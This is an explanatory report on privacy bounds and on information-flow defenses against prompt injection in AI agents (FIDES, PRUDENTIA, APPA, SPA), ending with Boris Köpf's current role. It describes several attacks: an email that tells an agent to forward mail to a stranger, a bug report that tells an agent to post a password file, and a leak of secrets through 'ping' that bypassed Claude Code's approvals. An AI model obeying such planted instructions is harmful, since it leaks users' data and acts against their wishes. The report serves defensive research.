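where p is the share of the records used in each step, T is the number of steps and σ is the amount of noise. The error function, erf, rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. More noise therefore lowers the risk, while more steps or larger samples raise it.

Suppose a developer wants to train for 5,000 steps and limit an attacker's accuracy to 51% when members and non-members are equally likely. The formula gives p ≈ 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 1, each step can use about 35 records.

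The formula takes far less time to compute than the standard numerical methods, so developers can try different settings before training. It leaves out an error term that is small only when there is enough noise. With a noise level σ of at least 1 and 0.1% of the records in each step, the result was within 0.01 of the numerical one for up to 50 passes through the data. Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula when σ is below 1.

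The formula is also less precise about attackers who claim to have found a member only when they are nearly certain. In one example with 1% false positives, it showed that an attack could identify at most 3.8% of the members, while a slower method gave a limit of 1.2%.

Cherubin and colleagues derived a second limit for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to guess the rest. In their tests, this attack was much harder than membership inference. A developer who needs to protect only the sensitive details, and not the fact that someone is in the data, can therefore add less noise and get a more accurate model. The second limit depends on the data, so the developer must do extra calculations during training.

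Both limits assume that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model. Most real attackers see only the final version, but the researchers tried and failed to prove a tighter limit for that case.

### Labels for a language model's answers

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) turned from training data to the documents that a model reads while answering a question. They labelled these documents, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted". The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

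Any document could have influenced the answer, so the safe default is to give the answer the strictest label found on anything the model read. One untrusted web page among ten trusted ones makes the answer untrusted, even if the model did not need that page. In a system that reads many sources, almost everything soon ends up with the strictest label.

The new method looks for a smaller set of documents that is sufficient:

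1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The method removes the documents with stricter labels and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer remains almost as likely, the method discards those documents for good.
4. The model answers again using only the remaining documents, and the system returns this second answer with their label.

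The last step makes the method safe. The search in steps 2 and 3 can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to cause them. But the model generates the final answer without the discarded documents in its input, so hidden instructions in them cannot affect the wording. A search mistake can make the answer worse, but it cannot cause text generated with an untrusted document in the input to be labeled as trusted.

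Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, and compared it with simply asking the model which documents it had used:

- **Invented personal data.** Each of 64 questions came with 14 documents, which gives about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. Asking the model worked for 2% with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.
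- **News articles.** A less strict label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The method found it in 57% of these cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.
- **Assistant conversations.** The researchers wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. A better label was possible in 20. The method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, against 9 and 16 for asking the model.

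The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from a small, handmade set of conversations. The news results are a better guide to messy text, although the researchers blame part of the drop on poor questions generated by GPT-4. The results also depend heavily on how far the answer's likelihood is allowed to fall in step 3, and the best limit differed between datasets.

The method's main weakness is that an attacker can still keep the label from improving by adding distracting untrusted text, and the system may then block something the user legitimately wants to do. The search also needs extra model calls. Two labels require only a few, but with many unrelated labels the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

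*Permit* (2026) takes a different approach to a related problem, controlling which information a company's model may use for which user. It intervenes inside the model during text generation, and reports that between 0% and 2.5% of protected information still leaked. This measured rate may be acceptable for some uses, but Siddiqui and colleagues' method excludes the discarded documents from its second answer by design. They suggest using their method to make other label-based systems less restrictive. One such system is FIDES, a defense for AI agents that Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

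## Defenses for AI agents and the present role, 2025 and 2026

FIDES protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. The main threat is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data an agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails could contain text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

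### Why lower odds are not enough

Most defenses only make an attack less likely to work. Developers train models to ignore instructions found in data, or add filters that look for suspicious text. Many products ask the user to approve risky actions, but people who see many such requests stop reading them. Costa and colleagues argue that critical uses, such as those in banking and medicine, need a defense that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

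There is good evidence for their view. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which Köpf wrote with Kolluri, Sharma and others, cites a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two well-known defenses every time and 12 others with similar ease. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, reaches the same conclusion. It examines 11 real attacks on agents, and in all of them information flowed somewhere it should not have.

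### How FIDES works

FIDES is a planner, the part of an AI agent that decides which model query or tool call comes next. A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation and lets the model choose the next step. FIDES adds information-flow control, which means it attaches labels to data, carries them through the computation and uses them to decide which actions to block.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and a result gets the strictest label of its sources. Its confidentiality labels can list the people allowed to read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article that Köpf and five colleagues published in June 2026, gives an example. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people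 who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own.

FIDES checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Another allows data to be sent only to people who have permission to read it.

With labels alone, one email from outside would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would block every important action that follows. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result in a variable if the result would make the conversation's label stricter. The planner's model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. Other results go to the model directly.

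If a task requires understanding the hidden text, a second model reads it. This "quarantined" model has no tools, so instructions in the text cannot make it act, and its answer goes into another variable. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed this division in 2023. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could also use the less restrictive labels of Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which they left out for simplicity.

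The hardest tasks are those in which the next step depends on the hidden text. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. The system forces the answer to be yes or no.
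3. The planner reads that answer and nothing else.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. These details stay hidden in a second variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second variable.

An attacker who wrote one of the emails can change the yes-or-no answer but cannot give the planner other instructions. FIDES labels the answer as carrying only one bit, and a policy can accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. The attacker can still put false details into the calendar. A stricter policy could require trusted details, but it would also block real meeting requests from outside.

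### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments. AgentDojo also has 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent perform. They paired each user task with every attack in the same environment.

The basic planner allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, about the same as the best earlier defense, which removes unneeded tools at the start and allowed 20. With the checks on, FIDES allowed none, meaning that no attack broke the policies. These counts come from a manual review, in which the researchers excluded attacks that the checks had blocked, actions that the policies permit, such as sending certain Slack messages, and attacks that only altered some text. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 for the basic planner, 23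 for FIDES without the checks and 3 for FIDES with them.

The basic planner also allowed no injections once it had the same checks. The checks provide the security, and the variables let the agent do more work under them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
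| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected planner to 50% for FIDES with checks. This is a large drop, but FIDES did better than the basic planner with checks in every environment except travel, where many tools are allowed to run on untrusted data. Some of the loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it did not need.

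In their introduction, Costa and colleagues give a much smaller drop of 6.3%. This figure is for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the policy checks turned off, so it reflects only the added difficulty of working with variables. The same comparison with GPT-4o gives a drop of 23.7 percentage points.

The test has two other weaknesses. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labeling its own data cannot know which types future attacks will use. They also left out the forced yes-or-no answers, which few AgentDojo tasks need, so the results do not show how well the meeting example works in practice.

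Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) report in *APPA* that leading models now resist AgentDojo's attacks without any added defense. But these attacks are fixed and published, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones, so their finding does little to weaken the case for policy checks.

### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES controls where data goes, but someone who sees an agent's sequence of tool calls may still be able to infer something about the confidential data that influenced them. To stop these implicit flows, the system would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. They also leave out leaks through timing and the size of network messages, side channels of the kind Köpf had studied for years.

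The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. For example, FIDES may infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. A policy can also wrongly treat a tool as safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that sent secrets out through "ping", a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping.

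FIDES also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. The model may misunderstand a request, and the quarantined model may follow instructions in an email to write a false or empty summary. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without reading the hidden descriptions of the transactions. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

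### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to defenses like FIDES because it sets a protected agent that must work alone against an unprotected agent that may do anything. Many real products instead ask a person to approve each risky action. The researchers draw a parallel with side channels, where the best defenses also look unattractive if judged only by their overhead. They therefore counted how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes without any.

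Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. In FIDES, the planner's model is not given the policies, so they can block actions it might have avoided. PRUDENTIA gives the model the policies and the conversation's current label, and requires it to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to declare a piece of data trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email is malicious, approving it removes the main barrier against all the instructions it contains.

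The AgentDojo results depended heavily on the model. Each cell gives FIDES first and PRUDENTIA second:

| Model | Approvals needed | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 / 23.8 | 56.3% / 61.4% | 50.3% / 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 / 16.4 | 64.3% / 69.8% | 50.1% / 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 / 19.2 | 75.7% / 73.2% | 53.2% / 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 / 7.3 | 78.9% / 80.0% | 57.1% / 72.7% |

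The approvals are average totals for all the tasks an agent completed in one run of the benchmark. PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES with GPT-4o, but less than a fifth as many with GPT-5. It also completed 72.7% of tasks without help, about the same as the 72.3% that a basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. All four models are now old, but the trend suggests that better models can remove much of the need for extra approvals seen with GPT-4o.

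Kolluri and colleagues also ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a test of agents that use websites. Attacks hijacked a basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. However, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading any untrusted text.

The security results assume that people reject harmful requests when the system asks them, but tired users may not. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost about twice as much per task as FIDES and four to ten times as much as a basic agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

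### Release in Microsoft's tools

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how it works with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with hidden instructions telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES labels the contents private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the system blocks the comment or asks the user, depending on the settings.

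Microsoft lists four limitations:

- If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, FIDES treats them as trusted and public.
- Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run remains untrusted unless the developer removes that text.
- Approval requests do not fully explain which labels caused the problem.
- The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time and cannot hold a longer exchange.

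The first is the most serious because one forgotten label can disable the protection without warning. Microsoft asked developers whether unlabeled data should count as untrusted instead.

The June article describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and in the GitHub server that connects agents to code repositories. The server labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because harmful text copied into a private repository would count as trusted. Copilot CLI enforced policies only for selected GitHub tools. The team planned to work toward a common standard for labels in the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools.

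### Label creep and independent comparisons

Microsoft's second limitation is label creep, an old problem in which strict labels spread until they block useful work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that pass information to one another. They generated thousands of random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, with 20 calls in most experiments, and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some.

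Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediate agents saw the data. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialized agents also helped. But no arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that systems also need safe ways to relax labels. Their simulation used no language models and could not hide data in variables or relax labels, so it explains why FIDES needs its variables but does not measure how well they work.

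Kravchenko and colleagues compared FIDES with their own system, APPA, on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When a policy blocks an action, APPA looks for a permitted way to continue. It may ask for approval of that one action, or read risky data in a separate branch of the conversation that returns only a few fields in a fixed format.

On 20 business tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues designed, APPA completed 87% to 91%, and no attack succeeded. Two setups based on the FIDES features in Agent Framework completed 36% to 46%, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. But APPA's developers also wrote the FIDES policies for this test, and they acknowledge that the policies did not cover several of the test's security rules, such as who may receive a document. The results show how much protection depends on the policies, but give little evidence of how FIDES would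 perform with better ones.

They also identified a problem with checking only the current labels before a call. One tool in their tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. The agent has not seen anything secret before the call, so this check would let the email go out. APPA instead calculates what the labels would be after the read.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, studied agents that remember information between requests. Such an agent might save a false bank account number from an invoice on Monday and use it on Tuesday when the user asks it to pay. Their system keeps the labels on saved data and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Its label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%, a large loss of useful work that also occurs with FIDES.

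### Present role and public statements

Köpf still works at Microsoft. According to his home page, he is at Azure Research, in what was formerly the Confidential Computing group of Microsoft Research. This explains why IMDEA lists him at "Microsoft Research, Cambridge", probably his earlier affiliation. The newer sources do not give the city he works in.

In September 2025, a talk notice from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden listed him as a Principal Researcher, and the February 2026 PRUDENTIA paper lists him at Microsoft. The June 2026 article, the most recent evidence, gives his title as Senior Principal Researcher in its byline and names him and Zanella-Béguelin as project leads.

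The talk at Chalmers was about FIDES. Köpf appears to have made no public statements about AI regulation or wider risks from AI, such as a loss of human control. The closest he comes is in the June article, where he and five colleagues give designers a rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user could also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection.
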